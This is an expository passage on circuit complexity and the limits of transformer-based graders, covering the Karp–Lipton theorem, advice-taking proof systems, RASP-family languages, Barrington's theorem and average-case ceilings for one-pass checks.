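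The theorem concerns the polynomial hierarchy, which extends NP by alternating "there is" and "for every". An NP problem is to decide whether there is a v that passes some polynomial-time test. At the second level, the problem may be to decide whether for every u there is a v such that the pair passes, or whether there is a single w that passes when paired with every u. Each further alternation adds a level. Most complexity theorists believe that every level contains problems the levels below it do not, but nobody has proved this. By Karp and Lipton's theorem, in the improved form that Arora and Barak present, the whole hierarchy collapses to its second level if polynomial-size circuits can solve every NP problem.

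The proof, as Arora and Barak give it, turns a "for every, there is" question into a "there is, for every" question:

1. Assume that small circuits decide whether a formula is satisfiable. Somewhat larger circuits can then find a satisfying assignment, by setting the variables one at a time and testing after each choice whether the formula is still satisfiable.
2. Take the question whether for every u there is a v that makes a formula φ(u, v) true. Replace it with the question whether there is a circuit C such that, for every u, the output of C on φ and u is a v that makes φ(u, v) true.
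3. If the answer to the first question is yes, the circuit from step 1 is such a C. If the answer is no, some u has no suitable v, so no circuit can output one.

The formula tests each assignment that the guessed circuit in step 2 produces, so the circuit does not have to be trusted. The two questions therefore always have the same answer. Any second-level question of the first kind can take this form, so the two kinds of question coincide, and the higher levels then collapse as well.

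This is only evidence, because the hierarchy might collapse. It also applies only to circuits that are right on every formula of every length, so it is consistent with a grader that is right on most of the formulas it is given, or with a circuit for one fixed size. Arora and Barak imagine a government project on the scale of the Manhattan Project to find a small circuit for 3-SAT with up to 100,000 variables. Known lower bounds are much too weak to rule out such a circuit, but someone who relies on a grader's verdicts has little reason to count on one when the author can supply a satisfying assignment.

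### Stored content alongside a certificate

Certificates are harder to find for the opposite claim, that no assignment satisfies the conditions. Logicians usually study this claim through tautologies, formulas that are true under every assignment, because a formula is unsatisfiable exactly when its negation is a tautology. No known proof system has short proofs of every tautology. Cook and Krajíček (2007), in *Consequences of the Provability of NP ⊆ P/poly*, introduced proof systems whose verifier checks a proof in polynomial time and may use advice.

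If the advice depends on the length of the formula, then k bits make short proofs possible for all tautologies exactly when the set of tautologies is in NP/k, which is NP with k bits of advice. Beyersdorff, Köbler and Müller, in *Proof Systems that Take Advice*, collect what would follow:

- With a constant number of advice bits, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to the problems that a polynomial-time program can solve with a constant number of NP questions.
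- With logarithmically many bits, it would collapse to the problems solvable with logarithmically many such questions.
- With polynomially many bits, it would collapse to its third level at the latest.

The consequences become less drastic as the advice gets longer, so the case against universal short proofs is weakest for the verifiers that store the most. It is not known whether advice shortens proofs of tautologies at all. Beyersdorff and colleagues show that uncomputable advice of logarithmic length can be replaced by advice that a polynomial-time program could compute with a few NP queries, with at most a polynomial increase in proof length. So for tautologies, it matters little that training can't produce uncomputable strings.

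Beyersdorff and colleagues show that if advice may depend on the length of the proof, one bit per length is enough to give a proof system for any set of claims, even one whose members no program could list. To prove claim number x, the proof's author submits a string whose length encodes x, and the bit for that length records whether the claim is true. These bits are the verdict table again, indexed by proof length, and the proof of an n-bit claim has about 2ⁿ symbols.

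Cook and Krajíček use the same bit to build a verifier that accepts proofs from every ordinary proof system for tautologies, after a modest amount of padding. The proof's author pads it so that the total length encodes both the original length and the program that checks proofs in that system. The advice bit for this total length records whether that program accepts only tautologies on proofs of the original length. If it does, the verifier runs the program on the original proof. Whether any one system can match all the others in this way without advice has been an open problem since 1989.

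The submission still contains the whole proof, and the stored bit indicates only whether the method of checking it is sound. A trained grader might use its weights similarly, to recognise which kinds of argument are reliable while the author supplies the argument. But a verifier that relies on a stored bit is sure to reject false claims only if the bit is right, whereas an ordinary verifier rejects them whatever the author writes. A grader that has learned to trust an unsound method will accept false claims from any author who uses that method.

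## Writing the check as a short program or a logical formula

Few people design checks as circuits, so it is hard to see whether a particular check is in TC0. It is often easier to write the check in a small programming language whose only operations are those of a transformer layer. Such a program also shows how many layers the check needs.

### RASP

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, introduced a language of this kind, RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language). A RASP program works with sequences that hold one value per token. It starts from the tokens and their positions, and makes new sequences with three operations:

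- An *elementwise* operation computes a new value at each position from the values already there. It corresponds to the feed-forward part of a layer.
- *Select* tests a condition, such as "these two tokens are equal", on every pair of positions and records which pairs meet it. It corresponds to the pattern of attention.
- *Aggregate* gives each position the average of some sequence over the positions it has selected. It corresponds to the averaging that attention does.

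For example, a program can check whether more than half of the swaps move the cup at position 3 (a majority vote). It marks those swaps with an elementwise operation, averages the marks with one select over the whole list and one aggregate, and compares the average with one half.

The dependencies between a program's operations determine how many layers it needs. Each aggregation becomes an attention head, which must be in a later layer than everything it depends on. Elementwise operations go into the earliest layer where their inputs are available. The majority check has a single aggregation, so it needs one layer. RASP has no loop whose number of repetitions depends on the input, so a program needs the same number of layers for every n. In models where a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, the program's selections must obey the same restriction, so *What Algorithms can Transformers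 Learn?* (2023) uses a causal version of RASP.

Weiss and colleagues tested these layer counts on trained networks. For each of eight tasks, they trained four transformers of the size their program predicted, and the best of the four exceeded 99.5% accuracy on every task but one. Removing a layer cut average accuracy at reversing a sequence from 99.9% to 23.1%, but accuracy at sorting fell only from 99.8% to 99.0%. The smaller network apparently sorted by counting each token and then writing the tokens out in order, which worked because there were few different tokens. A program therefore gives an upper limit on the layers a task needs, since a smaller network may use a pattern in the inputs that the programmer overlooked.

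However, writing a check in RASP doesn't prove that it fits in a fixed-size network, because RASP is too permissive. Yang and Chiang (2024), in *Counting Like Transformers*, identify three strong assumptions: attention is averaging hard attention, select can use any condition on two positions, and the feed-forward part can compute any computable function. The third assumption makes tracking the cups trivial. A program can assign each of the ten possible swaps a digit from 0 to 9 and multiply the digit of the swap at position i by 10^i. Averaging these products over the list and multiplying by n gives one number whose decimal digits encode the whole list. An elementwise operation may then unpack the digits and follow the cups, however many steps that takes. Under log precision, no number can hold n digits, so the program doesn't correspond to any realistic network.

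*Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. According to Yang and Chiang, the compiler has to restrict the select conditions and fix a maximum input length, and it only approximates the elementwise operations. RASP is still a good language for a first sketch, but a proof requires a version with weaker operations.

### Yes-or-no values: B-RASP and first-order logic

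*Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (Yang, Chiang and Angluin, 2023) introduces B-RASP (Boolean RASP), a language in which every value is true or false. In an attention step, each position searches the positions before it, or those after it, for the nearest or farthest one that meets a condition, and copies a value from there rather than averaging values. If no position meets the condition, it uses a default.

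The program needs only one such search to determine whether the last swap that touched position 3 exchanged it with position 5. It looks back from the end of the list for the nearest swap that touches position 3, then checks whether that swap is 3–5.

The same question can take the form of a formula in first-order logic, where variables such as x and y stand for positions in the list:

∃x ( swap35(x) ∧ ¬∃y ( x < y ∧ touches3(y) ) )

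The formula is true when some position x holds the swap 3–5 and no later position y holds a swap that touches position 3. A formula may test which token is at a position and which of two positions comes first. It may combine these tests with "and", "or" and "not", and put "there is" or "for every" in front.

Yang and colleagues prove that B-RASP programs and these formulas define the same properties, and that transformers with unique hard attention can check exactly those properties. The transformers in the theorem have no position encodings, and each token attends only to tokens on one side of it. The properties are called the star-free languages, because they can be built from single symbols with union, concatenation and complement, without the "star" that stands for repetition. "Any number of copies of ab" is star-free, because these are the strings that don't begin with b, don't end with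 a, and contain neither aa nor bb, but "an even number of a's", known as parity, is not star-free. With common wave-like position encodings at rational frequencies, formulas can also use the remainder of a position after division, for example to test whether the position is even. They still can't express parity, which AC0 circuits can't compute either.

### Counting: C-RASP and one check in full

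Softmax attention averages, which makes counting possible. Yang and Chiang designed C-RASP to capture this. Its programs use true-or-false values and whole numbers, and can add, subtract and compare counts. The only operation that combines information from different positions counts how many positions, up to and including the current one, meet a condition. The condition cannot depend on a pair of positions, so C-RASP lacks the general form of select.

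As a worked example, consider a grader of code or formulas that has to check whether the brackets balance. Two things must hold. Reading from the left, the closing brackets must never outnumber the opening ones, and at the end the two totals must be equal. As a C-RASP program:

1. opens(i) = the number of "(" up to position i
2. closes(i) = the number of ")" up to position i
3. bad(i) = true if closes(i) > opens(i)
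4. faults(i) = the number of positions up to i where bad is true
5. accept if, at the last position, faults = 0 and opens = closes

On the string "())(", the program computes these values:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | ( | ) | ) | ( |
| opens | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| closes | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| bad | no | no | yes | no |
| faults | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The totals are equal at the end, but the program rejects the string because of the fault at position 3.

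Yang and Chiang also define a logic that is exactly as expressive as C-RASP. It has no variables, because every formula refers to the current position, and #[F] stands for the number of positions so far where F holds. Bracket balance fits on one line:

( #[ "(" ] = #[ ")" ] ) ∧ ( #[ #[ ")" ] > #[ "(" ] ] = 0 )

The check needs two layers of attention. In the first, every position spreads its attention evenly over itself, the earlier positions and a special symbol at the start of the input. Attention computes averages, so position i gets opens(i)/(i+1) and closes(i)/(i+1) instead of the counts. Dividing both counts by i+1 doesn't change which is larger, so a feed-forward step can compute bad(i) by comparing the fractions. The second attention layer averages bad over all positions, and a last feed-forward step tests whether the average is zero and the totals match. If the two counts differ,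 the fractions differ by at least 1/(i+1), so the network needs numbers with about log n bits to compare them correctly at every length.

A formula without nested counts cannot check whether brackets are balanced. At the last position, such a formula depends only on how often each symbol occurs and on which symbol comes last. The strings "((()))" and "())(()" each have three opening and three closing brackets and end with a closing one, so the formula gives the same result for both, even though only the first is balanced.

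Weiss and colleagues also predicted two layers for a related task, which labels every prefix of a string as balanced, still completable or impossible to complete. But one-layer networks trained on this task still averaged 96.9% accuracy, against 99.3% for two-layer networks. A high test score therefore does not mean that a network has enough layers for the general method.

C-RASP can count, but it has no operation for finding the nearest earlier position that meets a condition, so it cannot answer the question about the last swap that touched position 3. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) lists both this pattern, known as flip-flop, and parity as languages outside C-RASP. B-RASP can express flip-flop but not majority, so neither language contains the other. Jiang and colleagues regard C-RASP as the better model of real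 transformers, partly because of a conjecture that it describes the tasks where a trained transformer stays correct on longer inputs.

### The depth hierarchy

The depth of a C-RASP formula is the largest number of counts nested inside one another. Counts at the same level can run in parallel, so the depth is also the number of attention layers they need. This sorts the formulas into a hierarchy:

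- At depth 0, a formula depends only on the last token.
- At depth 1, it can also use the total number of times each token occurs, which is enough for a majority vote, or for checking that an author has written as many tally marks as there are marked items.
- At depth 2, it can count the places where a running total met some condition, which is enough for bracket balance.

Each of these levels is strictly stronger than the one before, as the pair of bracket strings shows for depths 1 and 2. Greater depth lets a formula follow longer chains of events. Suppose a formula must check whether a list contains the swaps 1–2, 2–5 and 5–4 in that order, possibly with others in between. Yang and Chiang count the 5–4 swaps that come after a 2–5 swap that comes after a 1–2 swap. This method takes three nested counts, and a chain of k different swaps takes k.

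Yang and colleagues prove that, with unique hard attention, for every k some check is possible with k attention layers but not with k − 1. In terms of the cups, one such check is whether, among the swaps that involve position 3, k in a row exchange it with position 5. The proof covers transformers with any width and number of heads, but not softmax attention.

### Which logic bounds which transformer

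First-order logic can be extended to match the circuit classes. The predicate BIT(x, y) is true if the y-th binary digit of x is 1, which lets a formula do arithmetic on positions. First-order logic with BIT defines exactly the problems in uniform AC0. Adding majority quantifiers, which express "for at least half of the positions x", gives exactly uniform TC0. As Strobl and colleagues explain, Merrill and Sabharwal's 2023 result therefore means that every log-precision transformer has an equivalent formula with majority quantifiers and BIT.

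This is an upper bound, so it doesn't help show that a check fits. In 2023, Chiang, Cholak and Pillay found a lower bound for softmax attention. Their logic can express "exactly k positions satisfy this", add such counts and use remainders of positions. Every formula in it has an equivalent softmax transformer, and every constant-precision transformer has an equivalent formula. Yang and Chiang consider this logic too weak because it doesn't use the order of positions and two-layer transformers can evaluate all of it. They prove that their own counting logic is strictly stronger.

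Barceló and colleagues (2024) proved a stronger lower bound on what averaging hard attention can express, using a temporal logic that contains C-RASP and also allows arbitrary properties of single positions. At the time nobody knew whether softmax attention could simulate averaging hard attention, so the bound could not be applied to softmax attention. Kolaitis and Sengupta now report that softmax attention can simulate most kinds of hard attention using position encodings or other techniques.

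Some recent results are exact, but they apply to models that use a fixed number of bits. Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder–Decoder Transformers*, study the original transformer design, in which one part of the network reads the input and another writes the output. With floating-point numbers and no position encodings, such a model can check only properties that depend on how often each token occurs, counted up to a fixed cap. It can recognise "exactly five a's" but not "more a's than b's". Ahvonen and colleagues also report that transformers that round to a fixed number of bits everywhere except inside attention can check exactly the properties expressible in a backward-looking logic with counting, much like the one behind C-RASP.

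| Logic or language | Transformer model | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| First-order logic with order; B-RASP | Unique hard attention, masked, no position encodings | Exact |
| First-order logic with any properties of single positions | Unique hard attention, any position encodings | Lower bound |
| Temporal logic with "at some earlier position" | Softmax, floating-point numbers of fixed size, output part only | Exact |
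| Token counts up to a fixed cap | Softmax, floating-point numbers of fixed size, input and output parts | Exact |
| C-RASP | Softmax, masked | Lower bound |
| C-RASP | Softmax, masked, constant precision | Upper bound |
| Temporal logic with counting and position properties | Averaging hard attention | Lower bound |
| First-order logic with majority and BIT | Softmax, log precision | Upper bound |

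In the table, a lower bound means that for every check the logic can express, some transformer of this kind can perform it. An upper bound means that the logic can express every check such a transformer can perform. Writing a check in C-RASP therefore shows that it fits in a softmax grader's forward pass. To show that a check doesn't fit, one has to argue about formulas with majority and BIT, which express exactly the checks in TC0.

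### Trying the cups

Suppose cup A starts at position 1 and a program has to find where it ends up. The obvious method is to search for the first swap that involves position 1. If that swap is 1–2, the program then searches for the next swap that involves position 2, and so on. In the example list (1–2, 2–5, 1–3), cup A moves to position 2 and then to position 5, where it stays.

Each search is one attention operation, and it can't start until the previous one finishes, because the cup's current position determines which swap to look for. Four of the ten possible swaps involve any given position, so in a random list of 100 swaps the cup moves about 40 times and the program needs about 40 layers. For 1,000 swaps, it needs about 400.

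Combining swaps in pairs, as the logarithmic-depth circuit does, reduces the 400 layers to ten. In RASP, every position starts with its own swap and combines it with the rearrangement held one place back, then two places back, then four, and so on. Each round takes one select, one aggregate and one elementwise table lookup. But the programmer has to write out every round, and a list twice as long needs one more round, so each range of lengths needs its own program.

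A program that only counts has a different problem, because the order of the swaps affects the result. The list 2–5, 1–2, 1–3 contains the same swaps as the example list and ends with the same one, but it turns ABCDE into CAEDB instead of CEBDA. A formula of depth 1 cannot tell the two lists apart. A deeper formula can handle particular cases like this one, but not lists of every length.

No B-RASP or C-RASP program can check a claimed order of the cups, and the proof uses parity. If a list contains only the swaps 1–2 and 3–4, cups A and B end up reversed exactly when the number of 1–2 swaps is odd. A program that checks claimed orders could therefore decide parity, which neither language can express.

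### What a missing program proves

C-RASP is only a lower bound on what a softmax grader can do, so these results don't rule out a softmax grader that tracks the cups. Parity, for example, is outside C-RASP, but Strobl and colleagues report that Chiang and Cholak constructed a softmax transformer for it in 2022, using position encodings that include i/n and a value that alternates between 1 and −1. In experiments, however, transformers failed to learn parity even on strings of 2 to 50 symbols. A forward pass may therefore be able to compute a check outside C-RASP, but it would be unwise to assume that a trained grader has learned it.

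Failing to find a program proves even less, because a better programmer may succeed. For example, earlier constructions for checking that several kinds of bracket are correctly nested handled only simplified versions of the problem. Weiss and colleagues then found a program for the full problem that uses the same number of layers and heads however many kinds of bracket there are, although it requires one operation that basic RASP lacks.

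Small details of the set-up can also determine whether a transformer can perform a check. Yang and colleagues report that Bhattamishra and colleagues found transformers unable to learn to check brackets nested at most two deep, and argued that without position encodings they could not even express the check. Such a string begins with identical opening brackets, and the average of identical values is the same however many there are. A start symbol solves this problem because each of these initial brackets then increases the fraction of symbols that are opening brackets. Before concluding that a grader can't count something, one should therefore check whether its input format includes a start symbol.

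To rule out a check, one must prove that no formula defines it in a logic that can express everything the grader can compute. For the cups and a log-precision softmax grader, the proof again depends on the assumption that TC0 and NC1 differ.

If a check can be written as a C-RASP program, some setting of the weights performs it at every length, provided the arithmetic is precise enough. A given grader may still have learned something else. The networks trained by Weiss and colleagues didn't always use the programmed method, even when they were accurate. The one that learned to reverse sequences seems to have computed the length differently from the program.

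### Programs that a computer finds or verifies

Jiang and colleagues built the first tools that write C-RASP programs automatically and prove properties of them. To verify a program, they translate it into Lustre, a language for embedded control software, and pass it to an existing verification tool, Kind 2. Kind 2 can prove, for example, that one program accepts only strings that another also accepts, or find a string that the first accepts and the second rejects. No tool can settle every case, because it is undecidable even whether a C-RASP program recognises a trivial language.

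One method writes a program by random search, using labelled examples. The search changes one rule at a time, usually keeps changes that reduce errors, and occasionally accepts a worse program to avoid getting stuck. The experiments covered 18 languages, with 1,000 strings of up to 100 symbols for each. For bracket balance, the search took about four seconds to find a program that was right on 99.5% of the held-out strings, which was still wrong because a correct program would have scored 100%.

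Verification can close this gap if a correct program is already available and the aim is to find a smaller one. Kind 2 compares each candidate with the original, and if they disagree on a string, the next search includes that string among its examples. For bracket balance, 21 rounds produced a program provably equivalent to the original, with 28 seconds of searching and 42 of verification. The method succeeded on 15 of the 18 languages within its 300-second limit. In a harder variant, with only labelled examples and a partial specification, it succeeded on 11. For parity and other languages outside C-RASP, the search never reached 80% accuracy even on its own training examples.

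These proofs apply to programs, not trained graders. The search does not use a network's internals, and according to Jiang and colleagues the existing translations from transformers into C-RASP work only for idealised models. A verified program is still useful to anyone relying on a grader. It can supply any number of correctly labelled test cases, including long ones and ones that differ from a valid submission by a single symbol. If such a program can express the whole check, one can run it instead of the grader.

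## Recognising checks that one forward pass probably cannot make

The evidence that TC0 circuits cannot track the five cups is indirect. If they could, TC0 circuits could also solve every other problem in NC1. Similar arguments, some using classes larger than NC1, apply to many other checks.

### Barrington's theorem

Barrington's 1989 proof that the word problem for five objects is complete for NC1 turns any logical formula into a list of rearrangements. It relies on a trick with undoing, which works with rotations of three cups. Let a be the rotation that moves the cup at position 1 to position 2, the cup at 2 to 3, and the cup at 3 to 1. Let b do the same with positions 3, 4 and 5. Doing a, doing b, undoing a and undoing b gives:

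ABCDE → CABDE → CAEBD → AECBD → AEBDC

Cups B, C and E have changed places. If we leave out a and its undoing, then b comes directly before its own undoing and the row stays ABCDE. The same happens if we leave out b. The row changes only if both rotations are present, so these four steps behave like an AND gate. A whole formula becomes a list as follows:

1. A single input bit becomes one entry: "do a if the bit is 1, and nothing if it is 0".
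2. For "f and g", take a list that does a when f is true and a list that does b when g is true. Write them one after the other, then add the lists that undo them, in the same order. If both are true, three cups rotate. Renaming the positions gives any other rotation of three cups, so the result can go into a larger "and".
3. For "not f", take a list that undoes a when f is true, and add a at the end. The row then stays the same if f is true, and a happens if f is false.

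"Or" can be built from "and" and "not". An "and" makes the list at most four times as long, and a "not" adds one entry, so a circuit of these gates with depth c log₂ n becomes a list of at most n^(2c) entries. Each entry depends on one input bit, so a constant-depth circuit can write the list.

The formula is true exactly when the row ends in one particular order, known in advance. A TC0 grader that could check claims about the final order could therefore evaluate every such formula, and TC0 would equal NC1.

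The trick needs five cups. With four, each round of "do a, do b, undo a, undo b" produces a more restricted kind of rearrangement, and after three nested rounds the row never changes. Groups where this eventually happens are called solvable. He et al. report, based on a 1988 result by Barrington and Thérien, that TC0 circuits can solve the word problem of every solvable group, so constant-depth circuits can track four cups.

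Many grading jobs contain a version of the cups problem. For example, a program might have five variables and n lines, each swapping the values of two variables. To check what the program prints, a grader has to track the five values as it would track five cups.

### A catalogue of hard checks

| Check | A grading job that contains it | Outside TC0 if |
|---|---|---|
| Order of five objects after n rearrangements | What does this program print after exchanging its variables n times? | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
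| Value of a logical formula | Does this applicant meet a rule with many nested conditions? | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| End of a chain of one-way links | Which document is current, if each old one names its successor? | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Connection in a two-way network | Can anyone reach this server from the internet? | TC0 ≠ L |
| Consequences of if-then rules | Does this decision follow from the facts and the policy? | TC0 ≠ P |
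| Membership in a language whose grammar is part of the input | Does this file follow the format specified in the prompt? | TC0 ≠ P |
| Linear equations with non-negative unknowns | Can some mix of these ingredients meet every nutrient target exactly? | TC0 ≠ P |
| Output of a given circuit | Does this chip design produce the claimed output? | TC0 ≠ P |
| Satisfiability | Can all of these requirements hold together? | TC0 ≠ NP |

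If TC0 differs from NC1, it also differs from the larger classes L and P, but the reverse does not follow. The claim that the checks near the bottom of the table are hard therefore rests on the weakest assumptions, and those checks could remain hard even if someone found TC0 circuits for the cups.

Formulas are hard to evaluate because of their nesting, not their length. Yehudai, Amsel and Bruna (2025), in *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought*, study tree-structured questions, where each answer depends on the answers to smaller questions. Evaluating a formula is a special case, and they cite Buss's 1987 proof that it is NC1-complete. They construct a transformer with L − 1 layers that answers all such questions nested up to L levels deep, if the position encodings describe the tree. A rule with a thousand conditions on three levels may therefore be easy for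 a grader that fails on a much shorter rule with a hundred levels.

Following links is at least as hard as tracking the cups. We can draw a point for each of the five positions before the first swap and after every swap, and link each point to the one its cup occupies next. The path from cup A's starting point then ends at its final position. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* uses a reduction of this kind for a task with two chains, whose links appear in any order. Given a starting point, the network must name the end of its chain. Under the usual assumptions, for every fixed number of layers there are a chain length and a distribution of starting points for which accuracy stays below 100% by a constant amount.

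Merrill and Sabharwal list the connectivity problem as complete for L, and the problems with if-then rules and supplied grammars as P-complete. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) defines a problem in P as P-complete if every other problem in P can be translated into it by a program with about log n bits of memory. Circuit evaluation is the textbook example, because every polynomial-time program can be converted into a circuit.

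The general problem can be much harder than the version a grader is given. If the grammar is fixed, the check may be easy, as it is for balanced brackets. Merrill and Sabharwal also construct a transformer that reads a description of a TC0 circuit and evaluates it. Evaluating a supplied circuit becomes difficult when the circuit's depth can grow with the length of the submission.

Merrill and Sabharwal list solving linear equations ("find x such that Ax = b") as P-complete, but the textbook result requires that no entry of x is negative. Without this condition, circuits of depth about (log n)² can solve the equations, so the problem is probably not P-complete. It is still at least as hard as connectivity. We can model the roads on a map as pipes that carry water in either direction, and write equations requiring that one unit enters at town s and leaves at town t, and that inflow equals outflow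 everywhere else. These equations have a solution exactly when the roads connect s and t.

### A bare answer is as hard to check as to find

One might hope that judging a proposed answer takes less depth than finding one. If there are only polynomially many possible answers, it makes almost no difference. Suppose a circuit of depth D can check any claim about the final order of the cups. Then a slightly deeper circuit can find the order:

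1. Make 120 copies of the checker and give each one the same list of swaps but a different claimed order.
2. Run all the copies side by side. Exactly one of them accepts.
3. Combine each copy's verdict with the seven bits that encode its order, using AND gates, so that only the accepted order gets through.
4. Combine the results for each of the seven bits with an OR gate.

The new circuit has depth D + 2 and about 120 times as many gates. If the checker is in TC0, then so is the solver.

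The argument works for any answer of at most c log₂ n bits, since there are then at most about n^c candidates. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A grader that could reliably judge in one pass an AIME answer given without working could therefore find the answer with 1,000 parallel passes. This suggests that one can test a grader with little compute by submitting every possible answer to the same question, or a large sample of them, and counting how many it accepts.

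He and colleagues state the principle without this restriction. They say that if a submission contains only its conclusion, any shallow verifier of that conclusion is also a shallow solver. The restriction matters because a long answer can contain enough information to make checking easier. For example, a grader can multiply two factors of a 2,000-bit number in constant depth, but there are far too many possible pairs to try in parallel. Similarly, an assignment for a 3-SAT list serves as its own certificate.

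### The part of the check that survives

Constant depth is still enough for the parity test, which checks whether the number of swaps and the claimed order are both odd or both even. An order is odd if an odd number of pairs of cups are in reverse alphabetical order, and even otherwise. CEBDA has seven such pairs: C before B and A, E before B, D and A, B before A, and D before A. The example list has three swaps, which is also odd, so CEBDA passes. CEBAD has six reversed pairs, so it fails.

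A random wrong order passes 59 times in 119, or 49.6% of the time. On a test set with equal numbers of right and random wrong claims, a grader that uses only this test scores 75.2%.

The types of error in real submissions matter more than this average. The test always catches an author who skips one swap, because the claimed order then has the wrong parity, but it never catches one who misreads one swap as another, because the parity is unchanged. A dishonest author can pass every time by taking the correct order and rotating three of its cups, for example by submitting EBCDA instead of CEBDA. A grader could therefore score well on one collection of wrong answers and accept everything in another.

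### The ceiling of a task

He and colleagues define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that a constant-depth circuit can reach on it. For a fixed depth d and size exponent s, the ceiling at length n is

the maximum, over circuits C, of Pr[ C(x, r) = y(x) ].

C ranges over circuits of majority gates with depth at most d and at most n^s gates. The input x comes from the task's distribution, r is a string of random bits for the circuit, and y(x) is the right answer. The definition fixes d and s first because a large enough circuit could contain a table of all the answers for any single input length. The ceiling applies to every procedure that runs a transformer a constant number of times, however the transformer was trained.

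For random lists of rearrangements of five cups, a blind guess at the final order is right with probability 1/120. A circuit that computes the parity and guesses among the 60 orders with that parity is right with probability 1/60. He et al. prove, under an assumption discussed below, that no circuit of fixed depth and polynomial size does noticeably better on long lists. For every constant k, the accuracy of such a circuit on lists of length n is at most 1/60 + 1/n^k once n is large enough. Without written reasoning, small transformers that they trained on long lists fell to the accuracy of the parity shortcut.

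This bound on finding the order also limits graders. Suppose a one-pass grader accepts right claims with probability p, and random wrong claims of the right parity with probability q. Pick one of the 60 orders with the right parity at random and show it to the grader. If the grader accepts, answer with that order. Otherwise, answer with one of the other 59 at random. This procedure finds the right order with probability

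p/60 + (59/60) × (1 − q) × (1/59) = 1/60 + (p − q)/60.

The procedure has constant depth, so the ceiling applies and p − q must be below 60/n^k. On long lists, the grader can therefore do little more than test the parity, and 75.2% is close to the best possible accuracy on the balanced test set. If all the wrong claims have the right parity, the best possible accuracy is about 50%.

The result also extends to random lists of swaps. A constant-depth circuit can use a table to replace each even rearrangement with a block of about log n random swaps that has the same effect. The resulting list is almost indistinguishable from a list of random swaps.

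However, a ceiling depends on the distribution of inputs. He and colleagues give the example of lists in which almost every entry moves no cups. If at most three entries move any, a constant-depth circuit can find those entries and combine them, so the ceiling on such lists is 100%, although the general problem is no easier. A high score on short or mostly trivial inputs is therefore weak evidence that a grader can do the general check.

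### The assumption behind average-case hardness

The assumption that TC0 differs from NC1 implies only that every TC0 family fails on some lists. To show that circuits fail on typical lists, the proof converts a difficult list into a random one. Given a list of rearrangements g₁, …, gₙ, it picks random rearrangements h₀, …, hₙ and replaces each gᵢ with the combined effect of undoing hᵢ₋₁, doing gᵢ and doing hᵢ. Every entry of the new list is uniformly random, whatever the original list was. Each hᵢ except h₀ and hₙ is undone by the next entry, so the original list's final order can be worked out from the new list's using h₀ and hₙ.

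A circuit that beats the ceiling on random lists would therefore give useful information about any list. The proof repeats the disguise polynomially many times and compares the answers with a stored table of the circuit's typical errors. This would identify the right order on every list and so put an NC1-complete problem in TC0. Because the table is advice, the proof needs the nonuniform version of the assumption.

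The average-case result goes back to Miles and Viola's *Shielding Circuits with Groups* (2013), which uses lists of even rearrangements, so parity gives no information. As He and colleagues report it, the theorem assumes that TC0 ≠ NC1 and concludes that, for infinitely many lengths, TC0 circuits can hardly distinguish a random list from a random list that leads to one chosen order. A bound for all sufficiently large lengths needs the stronger assumption that every TC0 family fails on some list at every large enough length. TC0 ≠ NC1 alone does not rule out a family that works at infinitely many, widely spaced lengths.

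### What is proved and what is believed

The limits on AC0 don't depend on unproven assumptions. Parity is outside AC0, even for nonuniform circuits, and it is also hard on average. Under a bound by Håstad, which He and colleagues cite, AC0 circuits guess the parity of a random n-bit string with probability at most 1/2 + 2^(−n/polylog(n)), where polylog(n) is a power of log n. In the constant-precision model, a one-pass grader therefore can't do noticeably better than chance on long random lists in the two-cup version.

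For TC0, the proved lower bounds are far weaker. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, report that the best known bounds for circuits of depth d are n^(1 + c^(−d)) wires, for some constant c greater than 1. If c were 2, a circuit of depth 10 with 1,000 inputs would need about 1,007 wires. Simulating a single attention layer takes on the order of n² wires, or a million for 1,000 tokens, so such a bound can't show that a check is beyond even one layer.

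Researchers have made more progress on shallower circuits. *Super-Linear Gate and Super-Quadratic Wire Lower Bounds* (2015) proves that depth-two threshold circuits need roughly n^1.5 gates and n^2.5 wires for a function that is easy to compute. Because these bounds are polynomial, they don't exclude anything from TC0.

According to *Parallels Between Phase Transitions and Circuit Complexity?* (2019), Chen and Tell showed that bounds just beyond the known ones would imply super-polynomial bounds. A possible obstacle, according to the same paper, is that TC0 may contain pseudorandom functions, whose outputs no efficient test can distinguish from random ones. Many standard proof techniques would provide such a test, so they can't work if TC0 contains these functions.

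Researchers have proved that more problems lie outside uniform TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal cite Allender's 1999 proof that the permanent is outside logtime-uniform TC0. For an n-by-n table of zeros and ones, the permanent is the number of ways to assign n workers to n jobs, one job each, where a 1 marks a job the worker is qualified for. A log-precision grader with fixed weights is in logtime-uniform TC0. It therefore cannot correctly judge every claim of the form "binary digit k of this table's permanent is 1", because running it on all the digits in parallel would compute the permanent within that class.

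No comparable result is known for nonuniform circuits, where each input length may have its own circuit. NEXP is the exponential-time version of NP and contains problems far harder than anything in the catalogue. *Quantified Derandomization of Linear Threshold Circuits* (2017) treats whether NEXP lies outside nonuniform TC0 as an open problem. ACC0 is AC0 plus gates that test whether a count is divisible by a fixed number, and *Oblivious Complexity Classes Revisited* (2025) still names Williams's proof that NEXP lies outside ACC0 as the best explicit result of this kind. Researchers are therefore far from being able to prove the nonuniform assumption behind the cups ceiling.

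### An unconditional bound for decoders

Chen and colleagues avoided this obstacle by studying decoders directly. A decoder is a transformer in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, as in most language models. They proved the first unconditional limit for decoders with more than one layer.

Their task is a series of table look-ups. For example, a file might contain, in this order:

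- a table of each supplier's bank account in each year;
- a table of the supplier for each contract;
- a contract number;
- a year.

The network must name the account that was correct for this contract in this year. In general there are L tables, starting with the one needed last. The final token, called the query, determines which part of each table to use after the first look-up. With a starting value z₀, tables z₁ to z_L and query entries w₁ to w_(L−1), the task is to compute

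i₁ = z₁(z₀), i₂ = z₂(w₁, i₁), …, i_L = z_L(w_(L−1), i_(L−1)).

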